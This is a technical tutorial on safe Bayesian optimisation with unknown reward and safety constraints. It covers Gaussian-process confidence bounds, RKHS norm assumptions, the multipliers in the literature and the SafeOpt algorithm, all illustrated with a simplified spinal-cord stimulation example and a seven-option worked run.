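# Safe learning when both the reward and the safety constraints are unknown

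## Learning a reward and a safety limit at the same time

Safe Bayesian optimisation methods search for a good option by trial when some options are dangerous and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Each trial takes time or money and returns a noisy measurement, which the method uses to update a probability model of the unknown functions. It tests a new option only when it can certify that option as safe from the model and the data. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed the problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, with medical therapy, recommender systems and robot control in mind. Engineers have since applied the methods to quadrotors, rotational drives and walking robots (reviewed in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026).

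Suppose a patient with a spinal cord injury has an array of electrodes implanted over the spinal cord. Current through the electrodes can help the patient grip, but a bad choice of current hurts. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, ran 564 trials of this kind over ten weeks with one tetraplegic patient and a 32-channel electrode. In the simpler version used here, the clinician chooses the amplitude of the pulses, in microamperes (μA), and their width. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated brain stimulation with the same two settings, varying amplitude from 0 to 500 μA and width from 0 to 200 microseconds. They warn that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that tolerance differs from patient to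 patient. Limits found in one patient therefore may not be safe for the next.

Write x for a setting, f(x) for the benefit it brings (grip strength, say) and g(x) for the patient's comfort. There may be several safety measures g_1, …, g_n, each with its own threshold h_i. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues write the goal as

maximise f(x) over all options x, subject to g_i(x) ≥ h_i for i = 1, …, n

and they add a requirement that ordinary optimisation lacks: every setting x_t that the clinician tries along the way must also satisfy g_i(x_t) ≥ h_i. The clinician knows neither f nor any g_i. A test at x_t returns only f(x_t) plus noise and g_i(x_t) plus noise.

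The 2015 formulation used a single function for reward and safety, so a therapy counted as safe if its reward stayed above a threshold. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) uses separate functions because reward and safety often conflict. Its example is a robot whose shortest path runs close to an obstacle. Similarly, in the clinic, the strongest grip may come from a current just below the level that causes pain.

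Noise is a bigger problem here than in most engineering problems. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge cite a study in which brain stimulation shortened reaction times by 0.185 trial-to-trial standard deviations. The effect was highly significant over many trials but almost undetectable in a single trial. At that ratio, the clinician would need to repeat a single setting about 117 times before the standard error of its average fell to half the size of the effect. No finite number of noisy tests can determine g(x) exactly, so a safety guarantee has to be probabilistic. The user picks δ in advance, and the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no test in the entire run violates a constraint.

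### Three easier problems

If the clinician knew g, the difficulty would mostly disappear. As Berkenkamp and colleagues note, one could exclude the unsafe settings and optimise over the rest. Some limits in nerve stimulation are already known, such as safe charge density, which the clinician can look up rather than discover on the patient. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, give the example of a chemist who already knows that certain reagents explode when mixed. The chemist should write that constraint down rather than locate its boundary by "trial and error explosions". A real application will usually have both known and unknown constraints, and the known ones shrink the set of options before learning begins.

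A second problem, constrained Bayesian optimisation, keeps the constraint unknown but applies it only to the final answer. Gelbart and colleagues imagine a food company that wants the cookie with the fewest calories, provided that at least 95% of tasters like it. A bad recipe along the way costs the company one taste test. Their method can therefore pick the next recipe by a product:

score(x) = (expected improvement at x) × (probability that x meets the constraints)

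Expected improvement is the average amount by which x would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. In the clinic, a setting with expected improvement 10 and a 30% chance of being tolerable scores 10 × 0.30 = 3.0, while a setting with expected improvement 2 and a 99% chance scores 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. The rule selects the first setting, which is a sound gamble for cookies but will probably hurt a patient.

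Changing the rule to require a high probability of safety at each step gives a weaker guarantee than requiring it over the whole run. When Sui, Zhuang and colleagues compared constrained expected improvement with their own method, they had to divide the permitted failure probability of 0.1 by the number of tests, which leaves 0.001 per test for 100 tests. This strict limit made the constrained method too cautious to find the best option.

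In the third easier problem, some failures are tolerable, and the user sets a budget for them. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) allows at most B of T tests to violate a constraint. In *VABO*, by Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), each violation instead uses an amount of the budget that grows with the shortfall, and the total over the run must stay within the budget. Before each test, the algorithm checks that, with high probability, the test will use no more than a chosen share of what remains. The small risks from each test add up to a known total. For 50 tests and an overall failure probability of 0.05, each test may exceed its share with a probability of about 0.001.

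Xu and colleagues developed this method for cooling systems, where the temperature at the compressor outlet can run a little high for a short while without harm. They argue that methods which allow no violations learn slowly and can get stuck at a local optimum, and that allowing a few small violations leads to a better solution sooner. This argument holds as long as the harm is reversible and scales with the size of the violation. It does not apply to a seizure, which is not a small overshoot and cannot be averaged out over a run. Their formulation also links two related problems, since an infinite violation budget makes it constrained Bayesian optimisation and a budget of zero brings it close to safe Bayesian optimisation. It still assumes that the designer knows at least one setting to start from that violates nothing.

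### Why a method needs a safe start and some smoothness

If the clinician knows nothing about g, any setting tested first could fall below the safety threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "a hopeless task", and their first remedy is a seed set, S0, of one or more options known to be safe before learning starts. In robotics, Berkenkamp and colleagues get such options from simulation or from an engineer's experience, and the options can perform poorly as long as they are safe. In the clinic, a very weak current that doctors have already used on the patient would qualify.

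*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) both still assume that at least one option is known to be safe at the start, a requirement that has proved hard to remove.

However, a seed set alone does not let the clinician safely try new currents. Suppose the patient tolerates 100 μA and the clinician measures comfort there a thousand times. If g can be any function, the clinician still learns nothing about its value at 101 μA. Two functions can agree on the whole seed set but differ on whether 101 μA is safe, so a method that must be safe under both can never leave the seed set.

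What rescues the situation is an assumption that similar settings have similar effects. Its simplest form is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of options, where d is the distance between them. L is the steepest slope the function can have. Hold the pulse width fixed, shift the comfort scale so that the threshold h is 0, and suppose that comfort changes by at most 0.04 per μA. If comfort at 100 μA is exactly 1.0, then it takes a change of at least 25 μA to bring it down to 0, and every amplitude between 75 and 125 μA is safe without anyone having tested it. If the clinician knows the comfort at 100 μA only to within 0.2, the guaranteed value there is 0.8 and the safe range shrinks to 80–120 μA. The clinician can then test 120 μA. A result of 0.9, again to within 0.2, extends the range by another 17.5 μA, to 137.5.

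The steps get shorter as comfort approaches the threshold, and eventually they stop. If a stretch of painful currents separates the seed from a more effective comfortable region, safe steps will never reach that region. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims only for the best option reachable from the seed by safe tests, which may be worse than the best safe option overall. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues accept the same limit when safe regions are not connected.

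All of this depends on L being correct. If comfort can really fall by 0.1 per μA, the first step to 120 μA was risky, because comfort there could have been as low as −1.2. The measurement at 100 μA could not have revealed the mistake.

### Gaussian processes

The Lipschitz rule uses one neighbour at a time and always assumes the worst-case slope. A Gaussian process (GP) uses all the measurements together to give each option a predicted value and a measure of that prediction's uncertainty. A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of options have a joint normal distribution. Before any data are collected, the user specifies a mean for each option, usually zero, and a covariance for each pair of options.

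The function that supplies the covariances is the kernel, k(x, x′). A high value means that the function values at x and x′ tend to rise and fall together, so a test at one is informative about the other. Not every function of two options qualifies: the table of kernel values for any list of options must be a valid covariance matrix. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²)

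which equals 1 when the two options coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. Other kernels allow rougher functions; Gelbart and colleagues use one from the Matérn family, which corresponds to assuming that the function is twice differentiable.

After tests at x_1, …, x_t with measured values y_t = (y_1, …, y_t), the distribution is again a GP, with mean and variance

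μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tested option, K_t is the t × t table of kernel values among the tested options, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The first formula predicts the value at x as a weighted sum of the measurements, with the largest weights generally on the tests most closely related to x. The second formula gives the variance at x as its prior value k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the tests. The measured values y_t do not appear in the second formula, so the model's uncertainty at x depends only on which options were tested, not on the results.

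With a single test at x_1 the matrices become ordinary numbers. Let the prior variance be 1, the noise variance 0.01 and the measured value 1.0. Then

μ_1(x) = k(x, x_1) × 1.0 / 1.01

σ_1²(x) = 1 − k(x, x_1)² / 1.01

A nearby option with kernel value 0.9 has mean 0.9 / 1.01 = 0.891 and variance 1 − 0.81 / 1.01 = 0.198, so its standard deviation is 0.445. A distant option with kernel value 0.1 has mean 0.099 and standard deviation 0.995, close to their values of 0 and 1 before the test. In the clinic, with a length scale of 50 μA and a test at 100 μA, the nearby option would be about 123 μA and the distant one about 207 μA. The last column of the table gives a cautious estimate of comfort, equal to the mean minus two standard deviations.

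| Option | Kernel value | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any option, before the test | – | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 100 μA (the tested one) | 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.791 |
| 123 μA | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.445 | 0.001 |
| 207 μA | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.995 | −1.891 |

The first row again shows why a seed set is needed. With no data, a zero-mean GP puts the cautious estimate at −2 everywhere, below the threshold of 0, so it certifies nothing as safe. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues give this reason for requiring a seed set. After the test, 123 μA barely passes. It would fail at −0.444 with three standard deviations subtracted instead of two, so the result depends heavily on the multiplier β, the number of standard deviations subtracted.

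Repeating the test at 100 μA barely reduces the uncertainty at 123 μA. A second measurement lowers the standard deviation there from 0.445 to 0.440, and no number of repeats can bring it below 0.436, the square root of 1 − 0.81. The remaining uncertainty is about how comfort changes between the two amplitudes, and a method can reduce it only by testing somewhere other than 100 μA.

Fitting such a model during treatment is practical. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* refitted a GP model of how each rat's reaction time varied with stimulation amplitude as trials came in, and used it to choose the next amplitude. In all six rats, the search settled on a non-zero amplitude that shortened reaction times. For safe optimisation, the clinician would fit one GP to the reward and one to each constraint.

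### How complex may the unknown function be?

The kernel describes which functions are typical. A guarantee needs something firmer, a limit on how badly behaved the true function can be, and most of the theory states that limit with the RKHS norm. The letters stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that one can build from a given kernel. Place a bump k(·, x_n) at each of several options, multiply each bump by a weight α_n and add them up:

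f(x) = Σ_n α_n k(x, x_n)

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the inner product from which the size of such a function follows:

‖f‖² = Σ_n Σ_m α_n α_m k(x_n, x_m)

The space consists of all these sums and their limits. The norm ‖f‖ is small for functions that vary gradually between options that are similar under the kernel, and it grows as those changes become sharper.

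In the stimulation example, suppose comfort is +1 at one amplitude and −1 at another. If the amplitudes are 107 μA apart, with kernel value 0.1, any function with those two values must have a norm of at least √(2 / 0.9) = 1.49. If they are only 23 μA apart, with kernel value 0.9, the norm must be at least √(2 / 0.1) = 4.47. Assuming that the norm is at most B = 2 therefore allows this drop in comfort over 107 μA but rules it out over 23 μA.

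Sui, Gotovos and colleagues point out that with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function on a finite list of options has a finite norm. But a method that computes safety bounds needs a specific bound B on that norm, and knowing that the norm is finite is not enough to choose B. A clinician has no obvious way to tell from experience whether a patient's comfort function has norm 2 or norm 20.

A bound on the norm also limits the slope. For any function in the space,

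|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

and for the squared exponential kernel the square root is never more than d(x, x′)/ℓ. The function is then Lipschitz with constant L = B/ℓ. For B = 2 and ℓ = 50 μA that is 0.04 per μA, the slope assumed earlier. The reverse does not hold, because a function can have a modest slope everywhere and still have corners that put it outside the space altogether. A Lipschitz constant is accordingly the weaker assumption of the two, and perhaps the easier one for a practitioner to judge, since it comes in physical units such as comfort per microampere.

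The literature mixes two different assumptions. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues model their functions with GPs and then write that "equivalently" the functions have bounded RKHS norm. As *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains, a function drawn at random from a GP is rougher than the functions in the same kernel's RKHS. If that space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, the draw lies outside it with probability one.

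The difference affects what a standard deviation of 0.445 means. If the patient's comfort function really was drawn at random from the GP, 0.445 describes the spread of possible comfort values at 123 μA and can be converted directly into a probability. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the usual safety problem instead assumes that the patient has one fixed response function and only the measurements are random. The same 0.445 is then just a quantity computed from the kernel and the test locations, and a separate proof, based on the bound B, is needed to establish how many multiples of it will cover the true value.

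## How data become guaranteed bounds on an unknown function

After one test at 100 μA, the cautious estimate of comfort at 123 μA is the predicted mean minus two standard deviations, 0.891 − 2 × 0.445 = 0.001, which is just above the threshold. Before relying on this estimate to try 123 μA, the clinician needs a reason to believe that two standard deviations are enough.

The guarantee that safe optimisation needs has the form

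P( ℓ_t(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ u_t(x) for all options x and all times t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ℓ_t(x) and u_t(x) are lower and upper bounds that the method computes from the first t tests. Most methods use μ_t(x) − βσ_t(x) and μ_t(x) + βσ_t(x). The words "for all" stand inside the probability, so a single δ covers the whole run. If the bounds hold, a method that tests only options with ℓ_t(x) ≥ h never tests an unsafe one.

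The familiar 95% band, about two standard deviations either side of the prediction, is weaker because it covers only one option, picked in advance, at one time. The clinician searches the whole range for settings whose lower bound clears the threshold, which favours settings where noise has pushed the bound too high. Suppose 20 settings all lie just below the threshold and the errors in their bands are independent. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking safe, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, and the clinician would then test an unsafe setting. Every new measurement changes the bounds, so the same mistake can occur again.

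### Random patients or random noise

The band's second problem is that the meaning of its 95% depends on what is treated as random. In the Bayesian reading, the comfort function is a random draw from the GP, and a guarantee with δ = 0.01 means that if the clinician treated many such patients once each, the bounds would fail for at most 1% of them. In the frequentist reading, only the noise is random, so the bounds would fail in at most 1% of repetitions of the whole treatment on the same patient.

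The Bayesian guarantee can hold even if the bounds fail every time for one patient in a hundred. The frequentist guarantee rules this out for any patient whose comfort function has a norm of at most B.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved bounds of both kinds. Their Bayesian proof is short. A normally distributed value lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). Adding up this probability over every option and every round gives an upper limit on the chance of any failure at all, a step known as the union bound. The total stays below δ if

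β = √(2 ln(|D| π_t / δ)), with π_t = π²t²/6

where |D| is the number of options and t is the number of the next test. The factors π_t divide δ among infinitely many rounds, with smaller shares for later ones. If the clinician considers every whole microampere from 0 to 500, there are 501 options, and with δ = 0.01 the multiplier after one test is 5.04. By the hundredth test it has risen only to 6.41, because the number of options and the number of rounds both sit inside a logarithm. Still, 5.04 is far above 2, and it puts the lower bound at 123 μA at −1.35.

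Part of this increase is avoidable if the prior is right. The posterior probabilities are then correct for each setting given the data, however the clinician uses those data to choose the next setting. Srinivas and colleagues therefore prove a version that covers only the settings tested, which drops the factor |D| and lowers the multiplier to 3.60. This version does not apply to a fixed patient, because the choice of setting then depends on the same noise that distorts the bounds.

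### Bounds for a fixed function

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, derive a guarantee for a fixed function by assuming that its RKHS norm is at most B and that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian. The noise assumption means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R satisfies it.

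The prediction error has two parts. One would remain even if every measurement were exact, because the clinician has not tested 123 μA. In the RKHS, the value of g at any option is the inner product of g with the kernel bump at that option. This part of the error is therefore the inner product of g with the difference between the bump at 123 μA and a weighted sum of the bumps at tested settings. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the norm of g times the length of that difference. The norm is at most B and the length is at most σ_t(x), so this part of the error is at most Bσ_t(x).

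With B = 2, the first part of the error bound is 2 × 0.445 = 0.890, almost as large as the predicted comfort of 0.891. The rule of thumb β = 2 would be justified here if the measurements had no noise, but it leaves no allowance for the second part, the effect of noise on the prediction.

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bound of this kind that covers both parts. In terms of the standard deviation, their multiplier after t tests is

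β = √(2B² + 300 γ_{t+1} ln³((t + 1)/δ))

where γ is the information gain, explained below. Let the noise be at most 0.1 in size, and let the variance entered into the GP formulas be 0.01, as before. After one test at δ = 0.01 the multiplier is about 454. The lower bound at 123 μA becomes −201, and even at 100 μA, which the clinician has just tested, it is −44. The bound is valid, but a method that used it could never take a step. It also requires noise with a hard upper limit, so it does not cover normal noise.

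In experiments without a safety constraint, Srinivas and colleagues found that the algorithm did better when they divided the square of their Bayesian multiplier by 5. A multiplier that is too small can at worst reduce the reward in that setting, but the same adjustment removes the safety guarantee when there is a constraint.

### Information gain

The quantity γ measures how much a number of tests could reveal about the unknown function. For a particular set A of tests, the information they provide is

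I(A) = ½ ln det(I + K_A / λ)

where K_A is the table of kernel values among the tested options and λ is the noise variance entered into the GP formulas. The user sets λ, and it need not equal the true noise variance. The information gain γ_t is the largest value of I(A) over all sets of t tests.

The first test at 100 μA gives ½ ln(1 + 1/0.01) = 2.31 units of information. The amount a second test adds depends on the current the clinician chooses.

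| Second test | Kernel value with 100 μA | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 μA again | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 123 μA | 0.9 | 1.52 |
| 207 μA | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Repeating the test at 100 μA gives the clinician little new information, while testing at 207 μA gives almost as much as the first test did. In general, a test at x adds ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/λ) to the information gained, where σ²(x) is the variance at x just before the test.

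For smooth functions, γ grows slowly. With d adjustable settings and T tests, Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel. For Matérn kernels, their limit is a power of T times a logarithm, and the power is T^(6/11) for two settings and a typical smoothness parameter of 2.5. Finding γ exactly requires searching over all sets of T tests, which is intractable in general. A procedure that always adds the most uncertain option reaches at least 63% of γ, so dividing its result by 0.63 gives a valid upper limit. The clinician can compute this limit before treating anyone, because the variances do not depend on the measured values.

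### Smaller multipliers

Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the large constant. Their multiplier after t tests is

β = B + R √(2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The B term covers the noise-free error, and the rest covers the noise. Noise changes the prediction at any option x by at most R · N_t · σ_t(x), where N_t is a single number that summarises all the noise so far. Because N_t does not depend on x, a limit on N_t bounds the effect of noise at every option at once, however many there are.

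To cover all times, they build from the noise a quantity that behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game with no advantage to the gambler. It starts at 1, and its expected value is never above 1, whenever the gambler stops. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For λ = 1 this quantity is

exp(N_t²/2) / √det(I + K_t)

so, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_t² stays below ln det(I + K_t) + 2 ln(1/δ) throughout the run. The argument allows the clinician to choose each setting in response to earlier results, as any safe optimiser must. Chowdhury and Gopalan then replace the determinant with its largest possible value, which is where γ comes in.

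Their theorem sets λ slightly above 1, and λ = 1 is enough for the squared exponential kernel. Setting λ = 1 in the clinical example means giving the GP a noise variance 100 times the real one. The multiplier falls to 2.35, but the GP gives the measurement less weight, so the prediction at 123 μA drops to 0.45, its standard deviation rises to 0.771, and the lower bound is −1.36. At 100 μA, the setting tested, the lower bound is −1.16, so a single test does not certify even that setting. Multipliers for different values of λ are therefore not directly comparable.

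A doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori at the University of Alberta, completed some years earlier, already contained what was needed for a better bound. Fiedler and colleagues combine two of its results to obtain

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) − 2 ln δ)

This form works for small λ and contains no γ. Since ln det(I + K_t/λ) is twice the information in the tests actually made, the clinician can compute it from the settings tested so far and need not solve for the worst case. (One line in Fiedler and colleagues' preprint prints the determinant where its square root belongs, which counts the information twice. The next line has the form given here.)

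With B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the factor R/√λ is 1, and after one test

β = 2 + √(ln 101 − 2 ln 0.01) = 2 + √(4.62 + 9.21) = 5.72

The lower bound at 123 μA is 0.891 − 5.72 × 0.445 = −1.65, so the setting that passed under the rule of thumb now fails. The 100 μA setting is safe, with a lower bound of 0.42. The certified range extends about 7 μA on either side of the test, compared with 23 μA for β = 2.

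Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, 2025) report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proved multiplier with a heuristic, usually the constant 2. They suggest that the large constants in the first bound and the difficulty of evaluating γ may explain this. Even Chowdhury and Gopalan set γ to 1 by cross-validation when they tested their method on temperature sensors. The determinant form avoids both problems. Using the constant 2 has led to violations in simulations.

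The multiplier β can rise from one test to the next. If the clinician repeats the test at 100 μA, β rises from 5.72 to 5.81 while the standard deviation at 123 μA falls only from 0.445 to 0.440, so the band at 123 μA becomes slightly wider despite the extra data. Because the guarantee covers all times at once, the earlier, narrower bounds are still valid. Sui and colleagues therefore keep the intersection of all the intervals computed so far.

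### Several constraints and one failure probability

With several safety measures, a failure of the bounds on any one can lead to an unsafe test. If the clinician monitors pain, spasm, heart rate and blood pressure and gives each a failure probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one set of bounds fails could be as high as 0.04. Giving each a quarter of δ brings this limit back to 0.01. This again uses the union bound, so it holds even if the errors are related, as they probably would be for heart rate and blood pressure. Guaranteeing that the method also finds a good option requires valid bounds on the reward, so δ would then be split among five sets of bounds.

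Splitting δ raises the multiplier only slightly. In the example, using 0.0025 instead of 0.01 raises it from 5.72 to 6.07, and even cutting δ by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, raises it only to 6.80. Doubling B from 2 to 4 raises it more, to 7.72. The guarantee is much more sensitive to B than to δ, and B is harder to justify.

### Separating noise from lack of data

In the determinant form, the allowance for noise at 123 μA is 3.72 × 0.445 = 1.65, far more than noise could plausibly shift the prediction. The prediction there is the measurement at 100 μA multiplied by 0.9/1.01, so noise with standard deviation 0.1 in the measurement becomes noise with standard deviation 0.089 in the prediction. Most of the 0.445 is there because 123 μA has not been tested, which the term Bσ_t(x) already accounts for.

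Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, separate the two sources. Wiener kernel regression carries the noise through the prediction formula as a random variable, which gives the variance that noise alone causes:

s_t²(x) = R² k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻² k_t(x)

With λ equal to the noise variance R², the error at x is then at most

B √(σ_t²(x) − s_t²(x)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) · s_t(x)

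with probability at least 1 − δ. At 123 μA the first term is 0.87 and the second is 3.26 × 0.089 = 0.29. The total of 1.16 is less than half the 2.54 that the determinant form gives, though it still does not certify the setting.

Molodchyk and colleagues compared the bounds by running the same safe optimiser with each one on a function of one variable, over 100 simulated runs of 100 tests. Total regret was 117% higher with the determinant form than with the new bound, and 210% higher with a 2021 bound that also isolates the noise but whose multiplier grows with the square root of the number of tests. With the new bound, the safe region reached its full size after about 20 tests, while the other two took longer and ended with smaller regions. The researchers set B = 3 by fitting the true function, which a real user could not do.

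A more serious limitation is that the proof bounds the effect of noise only at one fixed option x. It does not show that the bound holds at all options together, so the clinician who searches for settings that look safe faces the same selection problem as with the 95% band.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. To close it, they apply the one-option bound at every point of a grid, combine the results with the union bound, and add a small allowance for options between grid points. The multiplier on s_t(x) becomes √(2 ln(4π_t Z/δ)), where Z is the number of grid points. A finer grid reduces the allowance but increases Z. In the stimulation example, an allowance of 0.01 requires about 600,000 grid points, and the multiplier rises from 3.26 to 6.29.

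In their simulations, with up to 1,000 tests and one to three adjustable settings, the new bounds gave a smaller uncertainty region than the determinant form in every scenario, and the advantage grew with the number of settings. The 2021 bound was better by at most 7.5% when there were few data, and worse when there were more. Teutsch and colleagues also cover correlated noise and noise with heavier tails. But if the user knows only the variance of the noise, the multiplier grows with the square root of Z instead of its logarithm, and the bound soon becomes too wide to use.

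Their proof treats the tested options as fixed, whereas the proofs behind the determinant form and Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound let each choice depend on earlier noise, as a safe optimiser's choices do. Among those of these bounds whose proofs directly cover safe optimisation of a fixed function, the determinant form is for now the tightest at λ = 0.01.

The table applies each bound to the single test at 100 μA. The third column gives the distance on either side of 100 μA that the bound certifies.

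| Bound | Lower bound at 123 μA | Certified distance | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.001 | 23 μA | This example only if there were no noise |
| Srinivas and colleagues, random function | −1.35 | 8 μA | All options and times, if the GP generated the function |
| Srinivas and colleagues, fixed function | −201 | None | All options and times, bounded noise |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, λ = 1 | −1.36 | None | All options and times |
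| Determinant form | −1.65 | 7 μA | All options and times |
| Molodchyk and colleagues | −0.27 | 16 μA | One option at a time, tests fixed in advance |
| Teutsch and colleagues | −0.55 | 9 μA | All options and times, tests fixed in advance |

Compared with the determinant form, the 2026 bound narrows the band at 123 μA by 43% but extends the certified distance only from 7 to 9 μA. Close to a tested setting, noise makes up a larger part of the remaining uncertainty, so separating it out helps less. After a single test, the next safe step has to come from this region.

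## SafeOpt, the basic algorithm

With valid bounds, the clinician knows which settings are safe to try next, but there are usually several, and the bounds alone do not determine which one to test. Sui and colleagues introduced this problem in 2015 along with SafeOpt, an algorithm that adds a rule for choosing among the safe settings. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, call SafeOpt arguably the most popular algorithm of its kind, and their own method uses almost the same safe set and selection rule.

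In this first version, a single function f measures both reward and safety, so an option x is safe when f(x) ≥ h. In the stimulation example, the clinician would measure only comfort and look for the most comfortable setting. SafeOpt also needs a finite list of options, a kernel, a seed set S0, a Lipschitz constant L and a multiplier β.

### Intervals and the safe set

After each test, SafeOpt computes the GP interval for every option and intersects it with the interval it already had:

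C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ [μ_t(x) − β_t σ_t(x), μ_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x)]

The interval C_t(x) has lower bound ℓ_t(x), upper bound u_t(x) and width w_t(x) = u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x). If the GP interval for an option moves from [0.2, 1.0] to [0.1, 0.8], SafeOpt keeps the intersection, [0.2, 0.8]. Lower bounds therefore never fall and upper bounds never rise, so an option that is certified once stays certified. Before any tests, C_0(x) is [h, ∞) for seed options and the whole real line for the others, so a low first measurement cannot remove a seed option from the safe set.

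The safe set after t tests follows from the Lipschitz rule, applied to the lower bounds:

S_t = all x′ such that ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1}

In the stimulation example, the determinant form gives a lower bound of 0.42 at 100 μA, which lets SafeOpt certify every current within 10.5 μA of that test. The GP's own lower bounds certify only those within 7 μA. The extra distance needs no further assumption, because the norm bound already implies L = 0.04. Tokmak and colleagues use the norm directly in the algorithm, replacing L · d(x, x′) with the norm multiplied by a distance computed from the kernel. For a single test at 100 μA, this certifies almost the same distance, 10.6 μA.

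### Expanders and maximisers

Every option in S_t is safe to test, but SafeOpt considers only two groups of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that always testing the most uncertain option in S_t would waste tests on learning the whole function, including parts that don't help locate the best option.

An expander is a safe option whose test might certify new options. To find the expanders, SafeOpt asks what would happen in the best case, if the value at x turned out to equal its upper bound:

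G_t = all x in S_t such that u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S_t

A maximiser is a safe option that might still have the highest reward. Its upper bound must be at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set:

M_t = all x in S_t such that u_t(x) ≥ the largest ℓ_t(x′) among x′ in S_t

An option can belong to both groups. The next test is the option with the widest interval in either group:

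x_{t+1} = the x in G_t ∪ M_t with the largest w_t(x)

When reward and safety are the same function, the options just above the threshold are also the worst safe options. They often lie at the edge of the safe set, where the expanders tend to be, so SafeOpt will test options already known to be poor if better ones may lie beyond them.

Later versions of SafeOpt define an expander in different ways. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, a safe option is an expander if it is the closest safe option to some option outside the safe set and is not a maximiser. This definition replaces the best-case calculation with a test based only on where the option lies.

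### A run on seven options

This example has seven options, numbered 0 to 6, and the distance between two options is the difference between their numbers. Let L = 1 and h = 0, and let option 2 be the only seed. The true values, which the learner does not know, are as follows:

| Option | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

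The first test must be at option 2. Suppose it leaves option 2 with the interval [1.4, 1.8]. Since 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 is above the threshold and 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 is below it, the safe set is now options 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also the GP gives option 1 the interval [0.4, 2.0] and option 3 the interval [0.4, 2.4].

The best lower bound is 1.4, and all three upper bounds exceed it, so all three options are maximisers. Options 1 and 3 are also expanders, because a value of 2.0 for option 1 would certify option 0, and a value of 2.4 for option 3 would certify options 4 and 5. Option 2 is not an expander, because even a value of 1.8 is too low to certify an option two steps away. The widths are 1.6, 0.4 and 2.0, so SafeOpt tests option 3, which has the largest.

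If the interval at option 3 shrinks to [1.3, 1.7], option 4 becomes safe, because 1.3 − 1 = 0.3. Suppose the GP's interval for option 4 is [−0.1, 1.9]. Its lower end is below the threshold, but option 4 is still certified by the lower bound at option 3. The table continues the run. For simplicity, each test changes only the tested option's interval, although a real GP would usually narrow neighbouring intervals too.

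| Option tested | Its new interval | Safe set | Expanders | Maximisers | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [1.4, 1.8] | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | [1.3, 1.7] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | [0.5, 0.9] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1 | [0.9, 1.3] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 3 | Stop |

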